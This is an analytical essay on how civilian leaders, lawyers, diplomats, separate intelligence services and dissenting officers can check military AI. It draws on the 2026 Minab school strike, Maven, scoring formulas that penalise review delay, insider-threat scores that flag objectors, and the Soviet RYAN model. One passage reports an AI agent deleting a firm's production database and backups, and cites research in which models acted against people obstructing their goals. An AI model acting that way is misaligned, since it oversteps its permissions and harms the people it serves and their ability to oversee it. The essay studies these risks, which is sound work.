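# Outside checks on military AI: civilians, diplomats, lawyers, independent intelligence and dissenting officers

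## Outside correction and where AI enters military decisions

Outside checks on military AI are the people and institutions that can correct an armed force or intelligence agency when it uses artificial intelligence to choose targets, interpret an adversary or plan an operation. They include civilian leaders and legislatures, diplomats, lawyers, separate intelligence services, and officers whose duty goes beyond obeying orders. Most of these checks long predate AI, which has changed the number and pace of the decisions they exist to correct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, after an AI-enabled system had cut part of the preparation from hours to minutes. One of the targets was an elementary school in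 the southern town of Minab, where two cruise missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

### Terms and sources of correction

A *security institution* is an armed force, defence ministry or intelligence agency, including its staff and systems. A *check* is a person or body that can correct a security institution and whose judgment does not depend on that institution. A military lawyer can therefore be a check if no commander dictates the advice, while a civilian consultant who needs the next contract may not be. *Standing* is the recognised right to be heard before or after a decision and to receive an answer. *Friction* is the delay, doubt or extra work that an objection or review adds to a decision. Commanders usually see friction as a drawback, but a review that never caused any could hardly change a decision.

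Five sources of correction recur in the debate, and each has something that a commander lacks:

- Civilian leaders and legislators can decide whether a campaign is worth fighting at all, and can withhold authority and money from it.
- Diplomats know what an adversary's signals have meant in the past and which private talks a strike would wreck.
- Lawyers can tell a commander that a weapon or an attack is unlawful, on an authority that does not come from the commander.
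- A second intelligence service can test an assessment against sources and assumptions that the first service did not use.
- Officers who refuse an order or report a wrong know how a procedure works in practice, which may differ a good deal from the version that reaches headquarters.

### Why security institutions correct themselves poorly

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, explains the weakness by comparing armed forces with civilian institutions. A hospital or a bank adopts AI slowly because its failures can lead to lost business or lawsuits. Military leaders see delay itself as a danger because an enemy may move first. Sullivan cites the January 2026 AI strategy of the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), which ranks slow adoption as the greater risk.

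Errors also mostly harm other people, namely the taxpayers who fund failed projects and the civilians near the targets of mistaken strikes. Even accurate software can harm civilians. According to Sullivan, two Israeli systems, Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel"), helped Israeli forces go from 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain, but commanders apply that test to each strike separately, so total deaths can rise steeply even if every strike passes.

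Secrecy keeps outsiders from pointing out errors in military AI as they do with civilian AI. A judge can catch a legal citation that a chatbot invented, and rejected applicants can sue over a hiring tool that discriminates. But few outsiders see a target recommendation, and in the United States the state secrets privilege and the courts' deference to the executive keep most disputes about one from going far. Hierarchy makes errors harder to correct from inside the institution too, since the person who spots a mistake is often junior to the person who has already committed to it. Sullivan describes institutional pressures that reward accounts of success. Sullivan also cites military research that traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias as a recurring cause.

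The aftermath of Minab fits this account. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, ordered the inquiry. It began in March. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that it had been nearly complete for months, yet the Pentagon had released nothing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed an intelligence review of the strike.

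Sullivan argues from incentives, but it would go too far to claim that armed forces do not learn. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, reviewers reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, and the department then added staff to prevent civilian harm (death, injury or damage that military operations cause to civilians). Armed forces also learn quickly from mistakes that the enemy exploits. When a missile misses, engineers look into it within days. But at Minab the missiles hit the site that planners had chosen, so nothing in the weapon's performance pointed to the error.

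### One decision, from database to strike

The record of the decision behind the Minab strike is unusually full, although much of it comes from officials who spoke anonymously. US doctrine describes targeting as a cycle in which commanders set objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners match weapons and forces to them, crews carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. At several of these steps, US forces in 2026 use a *decision-support system*, software that sorts information, ranks options or proposes targets for a person to approve.

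The Trump administration set the objective by demanding an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The order also shortened the time for finalising targets. When objectives are being set, civilian leaders and legislators can question a campaign's purpose and timetable, and diplomats can say how it will affect negotiations.

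Intelligence comes next, and software already does much of the first sorting. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) quotes Gregory Allen, a former defence official who helped design US policy on military AI. Allen says that in about 2019 a model could count 20 people in a drone photograph. A current model can produce something close to a first draft of an intelligence report, including that none of the people was there the day before and that they are standing beside a particular vehicle with particular weapons.

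The error at Minab was more old-fashioned. The files listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, part of a military compound. The school appears to have been fully walled off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and logged them, but in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting, so nobody preparing targets had to respond. A second intelligence service with its own access to the imagery and a right to challenge database entries could have challenged this one at any time in the following seven years.

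Staff then fed the uncorrected record into the Maven Smart System, a command platform from Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* describes the usual sequence. Machine-learning models scan the incoming data, identify objects and attach confidence scores to potential targets. Once a target is confirmed, the system suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a person either orders the strike or seeks approval from higher up. The Minab site became a recommended target for the first day.

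Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not establish where that expectation came from. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software. Nothing public contradicts the claim about the software. Apparently, both these staff and Palantir thought checking old records was someone else's job.

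A team of specialists in civilian harm might have asked about the school at this stage. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not compulsory. But Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, reducing Central Command's team from 10 people to one. Planners did not involve the team. The officials do not know whether reviewers would have raised the alarm.

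Lawyers and political advisers review a target once it comes with a proposed weapon and an estimate of the damage. Under British doctrine, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the legal adviser asks whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser asks "should we?" The essay gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in back-channel talks about a ceasefire. A lawyer could approve that strike, and only someone who knew of the talks could explain why it would be a mistake.

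Commanders and crews give the final approval and carry out the launch, and an officer who believes an order is unlawful can refuse it at that stage. After a strike, outside investigators work backwards from the damage. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. But the law on the Pentagon's annual reports of civilian casualties does not require them to state whether AI contributed, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

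### The same path in a crisis

A state deciding how to answer a threat goes through similar steps, but the last one falls to a leader instead of a launch crew. Erskine and Miller, who introduce a special journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, distinguish two ways AI can enter this process. In automated self-defence, a system responds to an attack by itself. In decision support, software helps officials judge what an adversary is doing and how to respond. When AI is used for decision support, diplomats and a second intelligence service can contest the assessment of the adversary, and civilian leaders can reject every option listed or ask for another. With automated self-defence, they can intervene only beforehand, when officials set the conditions for a response.

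Targeting tools and tools for this wider kind of planning increasingly run on the same platform. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reports that Maven has spread from intelligence into logistics, force disposition, modelling and simulation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, warns in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* that when several systems feed one decision, an error in the first can cascade through the rest, and that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, add that an unintended clash would leave diplomats less room to settle a crisis in time. Both warnings are inferences from how the systems work, and neither document describes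 a crisis in which these effects occurred.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public argument about military AI often concerns autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without a person's input at the time. A missile that homes in on radar emissions is an old example. Some Ukrainian drones now carry a module that completes the attack if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. With autonomous weapons, especially the more limited ones, they worry mostly about whether the weapon will reliably hit what its designers and operators intended. Systems that nominate targets raise the further problem that people may let them judge who should die. Lavender, which gives individuals a risk score based on data such as phone contacts and changes of address,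 belongs in this second group because a person still has to approve the strike.

For outside checks, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ mainly in when a review can take place. A lawyer or an analyst can review a decision-support system's recommendation before an attack. An autonomous weapon leaves no time for this after launch, so reviewers have to examine its design, testing and limits of use beforehand. A 2023 US directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Diplomats have given decision support less attention. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that autonomous weapons have long been a subject of international talks, while the place of decision-support systems in those talks is still undecided.

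However, the interval's value depends on how people use it. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a US congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. Two kinds of failure can make the approval meaningless.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The ICRC considers it especially strong under pressure and stress, which are common in war.

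A correlated error is a mistake that assessors share because they use the same data, model or assumptions. Ten reviewers who all rely on the same out-of-date database entry are no more likely to catch the error than one reviewer would be.

### The dispute over outside review

Opponents of more review worry that it would give adversaries an advantage. Hegseth told senators in April 2026 that the country has to stay ahead in AI, and named targeting cycles as one use. Allen, speaking to Lee, said that Russia introduces military AI faster because it cares less about civilian casualties and friendly fire, and that the existing American safeguards work. On this view, each added review gives a mobile target time to leave and an adversary time to fire first. Review also means that more people know the plan, and any of them might disclose it.

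Outsiders can also be wrong. They usually see only part of the evidence, and published death tolls for Minab still range from "more than 150" to at least 168. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warned the same congressional commission against treating AI as the source of every problem. Partisanship is another difficulty, because an opposition party has its own reasons to embarrass a government, and the government can use that to dismiss a sound question. Democrats sent the March letter about Maven and asked Hegseth the sceptical questions that Lee quotes.

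Supporters of outside review answer that the institution cannot see some of its own errors. Minab is strong evidence for this. The school had a website and a social media presence, and Amnesty International and Reuters later used satellite images and public sources to document that it was separate from the base and in civilian use. Their task was easier because they knew which building to look at, whereas a reviewer in February would have faced a list of more than a thousand. Still, the information was already available to anyone with the time to find it and the right to raise it.

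The main dispute is over how much time review would take. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That average assumes one person makes all the decisions in turn. Staffs work in parallel and prepare many targets in advance, so the figure conveys the pressure better than it measures the time available. More importantly, the wrong entry for Minab was in the files for years, and someone could have checked it in peacetime without slowing any operation. The same is true of any fixed site on a standing list. Opponents of review have the stronger argument when the target is a commander about to leave a safe house, because even a short delay can let him escape. Much of the disagreement comes from applying that argument to fixed sites.

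Another reply is that better software makes outside review less necessary. The ICRC accepts that careful use of these tools could reduce harm to civilians, for instance by tracking where civilians are. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, examined early US use of AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI reduced harm, and it found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced. This does not show that AI caused the rise, but anyone who would give up outside review because the software is accurate still has to show that it is.

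The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI for the review, as a "red team" that challenges each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the operation continues at full speed. Palantir has taken a step in this direction since Minab by adding functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies. Such a tool could well have detected a soccer pitch inside a supposed naval base. But it runs inside the system it is meant to correct, and if it draws on the same files as the original recommendation, it can repeat the same errors. The analyst's 2019 note about the school would have helped only if the tool could read the separate system where the note was stored.

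## Finding where software scores an objection as a threat

Palantir added its new Maven functions to raise doubts about targets. Other software can unintentionally discourage doubt. A planning tool may count the hours a review takes but not the mistakes it prevents, so the reviewer's work appears in the results only as lost time. A security tool may flag an analyst who keeps opening files on targets outside her region, because spies do that too. It flags her with a *threat score*, a number assigned to a person, event or state to indicate how dangerous it is.

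An inspector would need to look for the problem in the formula, the list of warning signs and the stored data. It will not show up in the institution's policy on dissent, because either tool can score an objection as a threat without a rule against objecting.

### What to inspect

An inspector starts with the system's objective, the score that the software is built to make as high as possible. In a simple planner, the objective is a formula that the vendor can hand over. If the system learned from examples or by trial and error, there may be no single formula, so the inspector asks how the developers rewarded the system in training and which results they counted as success. The inspector also needs to examine the office that uses the software, because a staff that reports only its average time from detection to strike has much the same objective as a badly built planner.

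COA-GPT, an experimental planner at the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a large language model to draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff compares before the commander picks one. Gallitelli (2025) explains the scoring in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. The system simulates each plan and counts friendly losses, enemy losses and a total reward. A plan earns 10 points for destroying an enemy force or seizing key terrain, and loses 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. The commander keeps the decision and can send a plan back with comments. Even so, an officer's proposal to pull a unit back loses as many points as losing the unit would, and a proposal to go round a village earns no points for sparing the villagers.

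The inspector then turns to the indicators the software treats as warning signs. If the software scores people or foreign states, its developers should be able to supply every indicator, its weight and the reason for including it. If the software learned its indicators from past cases, the inspector needs those cases and the names of whoever labelled them as threats. The inspector can also ask, for each indicator, how many harmless people do the same thing. A more direct test is to run one personnel record through the software twice, once with a formal objection in it and once without. If the score is higher with the objection, the software is counting it against the person who made it.

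Omissions are harder to find because nobody documents them. One way to find them is to list what the outside checks exist to prevent, such as a strike on the wrong building or the collapse of a negotiation, and then search the formula and the data for each item, since anything missing has a weight of zero. When Gallitelli compared COA-GPT's measures with the history of war, he found none for the will of the civilian population, long-term consequences or the uncertainty of combat. His criticism concerns the design of an experiment, and the developers may still add such measures.

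Logs can also omit the mistakes that reviews prevent. A log records the six hours lost when a review holds up a strike, but when a review prevents a mistake, it may record only a cancelled mission, because the strike that would have revealed the error never took place. Software trained on that log would associate reviewers almost entirely with delay.

### When delay costs points and error does not

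Suppose, with invented numbers, that planning software scores each option by its chance of success, minus 0.02 for every hour of delay. A strike has a 0.80 chance of success, and a legal review would take six hours. The strike scores 0.80 without the review and 0.80 − (6 × 0.02) = 0.68 with it, so the software ranks the unreviewed strike first.

The developers may have had good reasons for the penalty, since targets move and enemies recover. But a review changes both the time of the strike and the risk of hitting the wrong target, and they penalized only the delay. Now suppose the planner also subtracts 3 points multiplied by the probability of hitting the wrong target, which is 10% without a review and 2% with it.

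| Option (invented numbers) | Score with delay only | Score with delay and error |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the review | 0.80 | 0.80 − (3 × 0.10) = 0.50 |
| Hold the six-hour review | 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68 | 0.80 − 0.12 − (3 × 0.02) = 0.62 |

The order reverses, because cutting the risk by 8 percentage points adds 0.24 points and the delay subtracts 0.12. This result depends on the assumptions. With this penalty for a wrong target, the review is worth holding if it takes less than 12 hours. If it takes six, it is worth holding as long as the penalty is more than 1.5 points. The quality of the review also matters, because if the lawyers reduced the risk only to 6%, the gain would just equal the loss from the delay.

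A formula that counts error can still favor going ahead over review. For a commander who is about to leave a safe house, the right penalty for delay might be 0.05 an hour. Holding the review would then score 0.44, against 0.50 for going ahead. A formula that always favored review would be as uninformative as the first one.

The figure of 3 means that hitting the wrong target is three times as bad as hitting the right one is good. Leaving this penalty out of the formula is the same as setting it to zero. Engineers can't derive the figure from data because it is a political and moral judgment. If nobody with authority makes that judgment, the contractor who writes the formula makes it by default.

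The definition of success also needs checking. If success means hitting the chosen coordinates, the strike at Minab counts as a success, and planning software that learned from such results would assign higher confidence to the next strike of the same kind.

Faster planning makes a review seem like a bigger delay. According to Gallitelli, a staff traditionally needs hours or days to develop courses of action and can compare two or three, while COA-GPT produces usable ones in seconds and can generate dozens. A six-hour legal review is a small part of a two-day planning cycle. When the plan takes seconds, the same review accounts for nearly all of the delay, even though the lawyers work no more slowly than before. Gallitelli also relays a claim that brigades with Maven matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq War with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. That would be a hundredfold gain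 in efficiency, but it would also leave 1,980 fewer people who might notice a mistake, such as a school identified as a military building.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that ethical and legal limits are more effective when built into a model's objectives, interface and escalation thresholds than when applied through "episodic external review." The worked example partly supports this, because the risk of a wrong target changed the ranking only once it was in the formula. But that risk fell from 10% to 2% because people examined the target. If a force added a penalty for error to the objective and removed the reviewers, the planner would score the strike more accurately, but the strike would be just as likely to hit the wrong target.

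So far a person still chooses from the planner's list. An AI agent, software that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, can also act on the option it ranks highest. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that met mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the firm's production database and its backups. The chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run such commands without confirmation. The obstacle in that case was technical, and nobody had objected to anything. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that, in fictional test settings, models from several developers sometimes acted against people who stood in the way of the models' goals.

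### When objecting looks like spying

Software that looks for insider threats scores an objector directly, whereas planners usually affect one only indirectly. An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who might use it to harm the institution by spying, sabotage, leaking or carelessness. Agencies have good reason to look for such people, and the software usually does so by learning what behavior is normal and flagging departures from it.

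FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, which discusses a 2026 guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists some typical warning signs: a user connects to unfamiliar resources, works outside the usual workflow, tries to reach sensitive areas or looks for information beyond their normal responsibilities. Commercial products turn such signs into scores. The CybersecTools product listing *DTEX Government* describes software that compares employees with a baseline for their role, department and location, and calculates a changing risk score from the differences. It also advertises AI-driven investigations into who is risky and why. These are a vendor's descriptions and give no error rates. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examines AI for insider-threat programmes at nuclear sites.

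To get the targeting entry corrected, the analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 might have had to search another office's database, request old imagery of a site outside the current assignment, write to strangers in another command and keep copies to prove the case. A monitoring system could count each of these steps as a deviation, so an objector who collected better evidence could also accumulate more deviations.

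The channel an objector chooses can make the objection look more like a threat. Just Security warns US federal employees that messages about whistleblowing on work devices may not be private, and notes that President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who would normally receive such complaints. An objector who no longer trusts the usual recipient will try a less common one, which looks even more unusual in the data.

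The indicators still have some basis, because spies do search outside their duties and copy files. But objectors do the same, and there are far more of them. In a second example with invented numbers, an agency has 100,000 staff, of whom 10 are spies and 1,000 have lodged objections. For simplicity, the example assumes that no spy has objected.

| Group (invented numbers) | Staff | Share flagged | People flagged |
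|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Objectors | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 98,990 | 1% | about 990 |

The software catches 8 of the 10 spies, which a vendor could fairly advertise as an 80% detection rate. It also produces about 1,098 alerts, so only one in roughly 137 points to a spy. Because spies are so rare (a low base rate), even a small error rate among honest staff produces far more false alerts than true ones. For at least half of the alerts to be correct, the software could flag no more than 8 of the 99,990 honest employees.

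Objectors are the worst affected. They make up 1% of the staff but 9% of the alerts, and they are ten times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary colleague. Careful investigators would clear them all, but their colleagues would still learn that people who object tend to be investigated, and some would keep their next doubt to themselves. No statistic on the software's accuracy would show this loss.

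### AI monitoring of officials since 2025

Most of the public evidence that governments use AI to monitor their own officials is American. Much of it comes from unnamed people, and officials have confirmed only narrower claims.

In March 2025 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced an investigation of the intelligence agencies' secure chat platforms. Government Executive (2025) reported that the investigation was meant to track leakers and identify discussions the office considered obscene or unprofessional. Gabbard said she had already fired more than 100 officers after an earlier discovery of such chats. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part in the investigation, but in June 2025 Gabbard told a technology conference that AI could run human resources programmes and scan sensitive documents before declassification, according to an Associated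 Press report in Newsday.

The Pentagon has confirmed a plan to use automated tools to vet the academics it funds. Its inspector general had found that nobody was thoroughly checking researchers' disclosures of foreign ties and that two people oversaw 27,000 awards. According to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026), a January directive required the department's AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring." The department says the tools will support human experts. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that vets people for security clearances, calls such tools extremely useful for finding patterns in large datasets but wants human analysts to judge context and intent. University representatives said that earlier AI-assisted assessments had drawn false conclusions about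 research with Chinese partners. Some academics also fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges.

The claims about political monitoring are more serious and less certain. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* included claims about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a civilian regulator. Two people said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to search staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk. A third source familiar with the agency gave a similar account. Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using AI in this way. The agency said it was looking at AI to improve its administration and was not using it in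 personnel decisions made with Musk's team, but did not directly address surveillance.

The question was still open nearly a year later. In March 2026 the group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility requested any keyword alert lists the agency held and any reports scoring employees on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment," according to Mondaq's *PEER Seeks Information On EPA's Use Of AI*. The request does not show that such records exist.

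A similar allegation concerns the intelligence agencies. Gabbard set up a Director's Initiatives Group in 2025, and her office, ODNI, lists its tasks in *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)* as investigating the "weaponization" of intelligence, rooting out politicisation and exposing leaks. In July of that year, according to Marcus's *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, the Washington Post reported that the group had sought emails and chat logs from several agencies so that it could use AI to find employees who opposed the administration's agenda. The Post's sources said the effort had so far failed. Gabbard's spokesperson disputed the report.

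Six members of Congress then wrote to the acting inspector general for the intelligence agencies. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Lofgren (2025), they asked whether the group had obtained any communications, which contractors' technology it used and whether anyone had faced discipline as a result. The members relied on the newspaper for the underlying claims. In February 2026 Gabbard confirmed that she had closed the group and reassigned its staff, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (2026). Two sources linked the closure to missteps. Her office denied any errors and said it had always meant the group to be temporary, according to StratNews Global's *Tulsi Gabbard Disbands Intelligence Task Force Amid Scrutiny*.

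This record contains no confirmed case of software flagging an official for raising an objection, but secrecy limits what we can conclude from that. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that the Department of Defense is exempt from some of the requirements to report how agencies use AI, so the public cannot look up which AI systems it uses. A rumour of monitoring can also silence people, even if the software doesn't exist. One of the sources at the environmental agency recalled a manager's advice to staff: "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

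### RYAN and the score for a whole country

Indicators and scores caused trouble long before modern AI. In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services went on alert for signs of US preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer (1997), a study for the CIA, traces the history of the accompanying collection programme, known as RYAN. According to a CIA article on the same period, Soviet leaders wanted the data less to retaliate than to strike first if an attack seemed close.

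KGB officers abroad received lists of things to watch. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers were to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours, and to follow the movements of people who would take part in a decision to attack. Another sign was a rise in the price paid for donated blood, even though British donors are not paid. Most of these signs have ordinary explanations, such as a budget deadline that keeps a ministry working late.

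By Gordievsky's account, he and his colleagues in London did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them and nobody wanted to risk a career by arguing. Moscow read the reports, grew more alarmed and asked for more. This account comes from one defector and his co-author, but the pattern is familiar from other wars. Gallitelli describes how US units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors measured progress by the body count. In London, an officer who thought the lit windows meant nothing had no indicator under which to report that opinion, so the analysts received data about the windows but not his doubt.

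The other part of the programme was a computer model. The fullest public description of it is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advised the US president on intelligence. The review calls the model VRYAN. The KGB developed it in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. A staff of about 200 entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received a monthly report.

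The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The KGB's experts reportedly considered the country safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. At 40 the position became critical. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. One passage, partly censored, refers to a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of that point. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to operational plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Politburo.

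This design has faults under all three inspection questions. The model's main purpose was to find moments when Soviet weakness might tempt the United States to strike, so its most important output was an alarm. Its chief warning sign was Soviet decline relative to the United States, on the premise that a country with decisive superiority might be inclined to use it. American power was fixed at 100, so several bad years for the Soviet economy could push the score towards the danger line even if nothing changed in Washington. American intentions entered the model only through that premise. A reassuring message from a US diplomat would not have changed the score unless someone had made it one of the 40,000 elements. The reported thresholds also did not account for the harm of a false alarm, even though one might have led to nuclear war.

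A flawed score can still impress its readers. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and it seemed to express a confusing balance of power in numbers. American agencies may have unintentionally added to the alarm. According to the FBI, those that ran double agents sometimes gave them military material that a suspicious reader could take as evidence of plans for a first strike.

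How close all this came to war is disputed. The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during it. The Board concluded that the fear in Moscow was real, and Fischer thinks so too, though the Board described its account as a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. US intelligence analysts had dismissed the Soviet warnings as propaganda in their 1984 estimates. Historians including Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles believe that later writers have exaggerated the danger. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles uses records from the former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that the exercise did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war.

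If Miles is right, RYAN is weak evidence that a bad score can nearly start a war, but it is still good evidence of how institutions produce bad scores. Its officers collected doubtful signs and its index was one-sided, whatever the Politburo believed in November 1983, although the details of both come largely from defectors and Western intelligence.

### Remedies

A planner that subtracts points for delay should also subtract them for error. The institution has to record what reviews find, including strikes it cancelled or moved, so that real figures can replace the invented 10% and 2%. The official answerable for the operation should set the penalty for a wrong target in writing, and the staff should check whether doubling or halving it changes the ranking. Where the law requires a review, the planner should exclude any option that skips it rather than subtract points, because a large enough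 bonus for speed can always outweigh a penalty.

Threat scores for foreign states need the same treatment. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed a very similar approach after studying how US analysts had handled the war scare. For each serious interpretation of the evidence, analysts would estimate the probability that it is correct and, separately, the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought the Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still advised caution, because being wrong would have been so dangerous.

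US law offers a starting point for collecting such figures. The defence policy act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how their AI performs on efficacy, safety, fairness, accountability, lawfulness and several other criteria. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomes the duty but calls the framework threadbare compared with White House guidance from 2024, which provided for an independent reviewing authority and whistleblower mechanisms. That guidance let agencies waive its safeguards, and its future is uncertain. Toh worries most that broad words such as "efficacy" will lead to box-checking unless agencies turn them into concrete specifications. For insider-threat software, one such specification would compare how often it flags people who have objected with how often it flags comparable colleagues.

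That comparison leads to the remedy for the second worked example, which is to keep protected objections out of threat scores. A protected objection is one that an employee makes through a channel where the law or the institution's rules forbid retaliation. Deleting the record of the objection from the software's data is easy, but the searches, copied files and unusual messages that went with it would remain and could raise the score by themselves. So the office that receives objections should hold its records separately and be able to confirm, when an alert arises, that the activity belonged to an open case, without revealing what the objection was about.

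Suppose this lowered the rate for objectors in the invented agency from 10% to the 1% that applies to everyone else. The software would flag 10 of them instead of 100 and still catch the same 8 spies. In practice the results may be worse, because a spy could lodge an objection as cover, and security officers are right to worry about that. The exemption should therefore cover only the act of objecting and the searches it reasonably required, leaving everything else the person does open to scrutiny. An employee who questions a target file and also sends unrelated secrets to a private account would still set off an alert. If the agency missed one spy as a result of the exemption, it would have to weigh that loss against 90 fewer investigations of people who were doing what it had asked them to do. Leaders may disagree about the answer, but they should see these figures before they choose.

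Someone outside the institution should also review the indicators. The people who run a threat-scoring system have usually helped to choose its warning signs, and they can see an unexpected alert as proof that the system works. An outside reviewer needs the full list with its weights, a sample of past alerts with their outcomes, and the authority to demand an answer when an indicator makes no sense. Giving the reviewer a security clearance and keeping the list secret would address security officials' objection that publishing it would teach spies what to avoid. The job doesn't always require technical skill. Blood donors in Britain are unpaid, so anyone who had given blood there could have corrected the KGB's indicator about the price of blood.

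## Civilian leaders and legislatures

In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should decide how much weight a military planner gives to the risk of striking the wrong building, because that is a political judgment. Research on *civilian control* is about how elected leaders and legislatures can direct an armed force that knows far more about fighting than they do. Its best-known theories predate software that drafts military options, and they differ on how closely civilians should supervise.

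### How closely civilians should look

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that civilians get the most capable and obedient army by leaving officers to run their own field. He saw officers as professionals, like doctors, with long training and a duty to society. In his model, civilians choose the goals of policy and officers choose the military means, and in return officers stay out of politics.

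This bargain assumes that officers make the choices. A decision-support system gives part of the choice to engineers, who hold no commission and usually have no military training. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Ashley Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, points out that engineers put values into an algorithm when they pick its initial weights and the outcomes it should favour. By Huntington's reasoning, civilians defer to a commander because the advice comes from a member of the military profession. That reason does not apply to a ranking from a contractor's system, even if a commander presents it. The bargain still works if the commander can explain the ranking and is willing to depart from it.

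Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) starts from the premise that officers may not do what civilians want. It borrows the principal-agent model from economics, in which an employer (the principal) cannot fully observe an employee (the agent). Officers may carry out civilian wishes faithfully or "shirk", for instance by overstating what an option they dislike would require. They are more likely to shirk the further their preferences are from the civilians' and the less likely civilians are to notice and punish it. Feaver also holds that civilians have a "right to be wrong." Officers can estimate a danger, but only civilians can decide how much danger the country should accept, and officers should carry out that decision even if they think it is a mistake.

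Planning software adds another part of military decision-making that civilians cannot fully observe. Suppose the software generates dozens of options and a minister sees three, all of them strikes. The minister cannot tell whether waiting was among the original options. Civilians' right to be wrong covers the choices they make, and is hard to extend to an option that a formula removed before they saw it.

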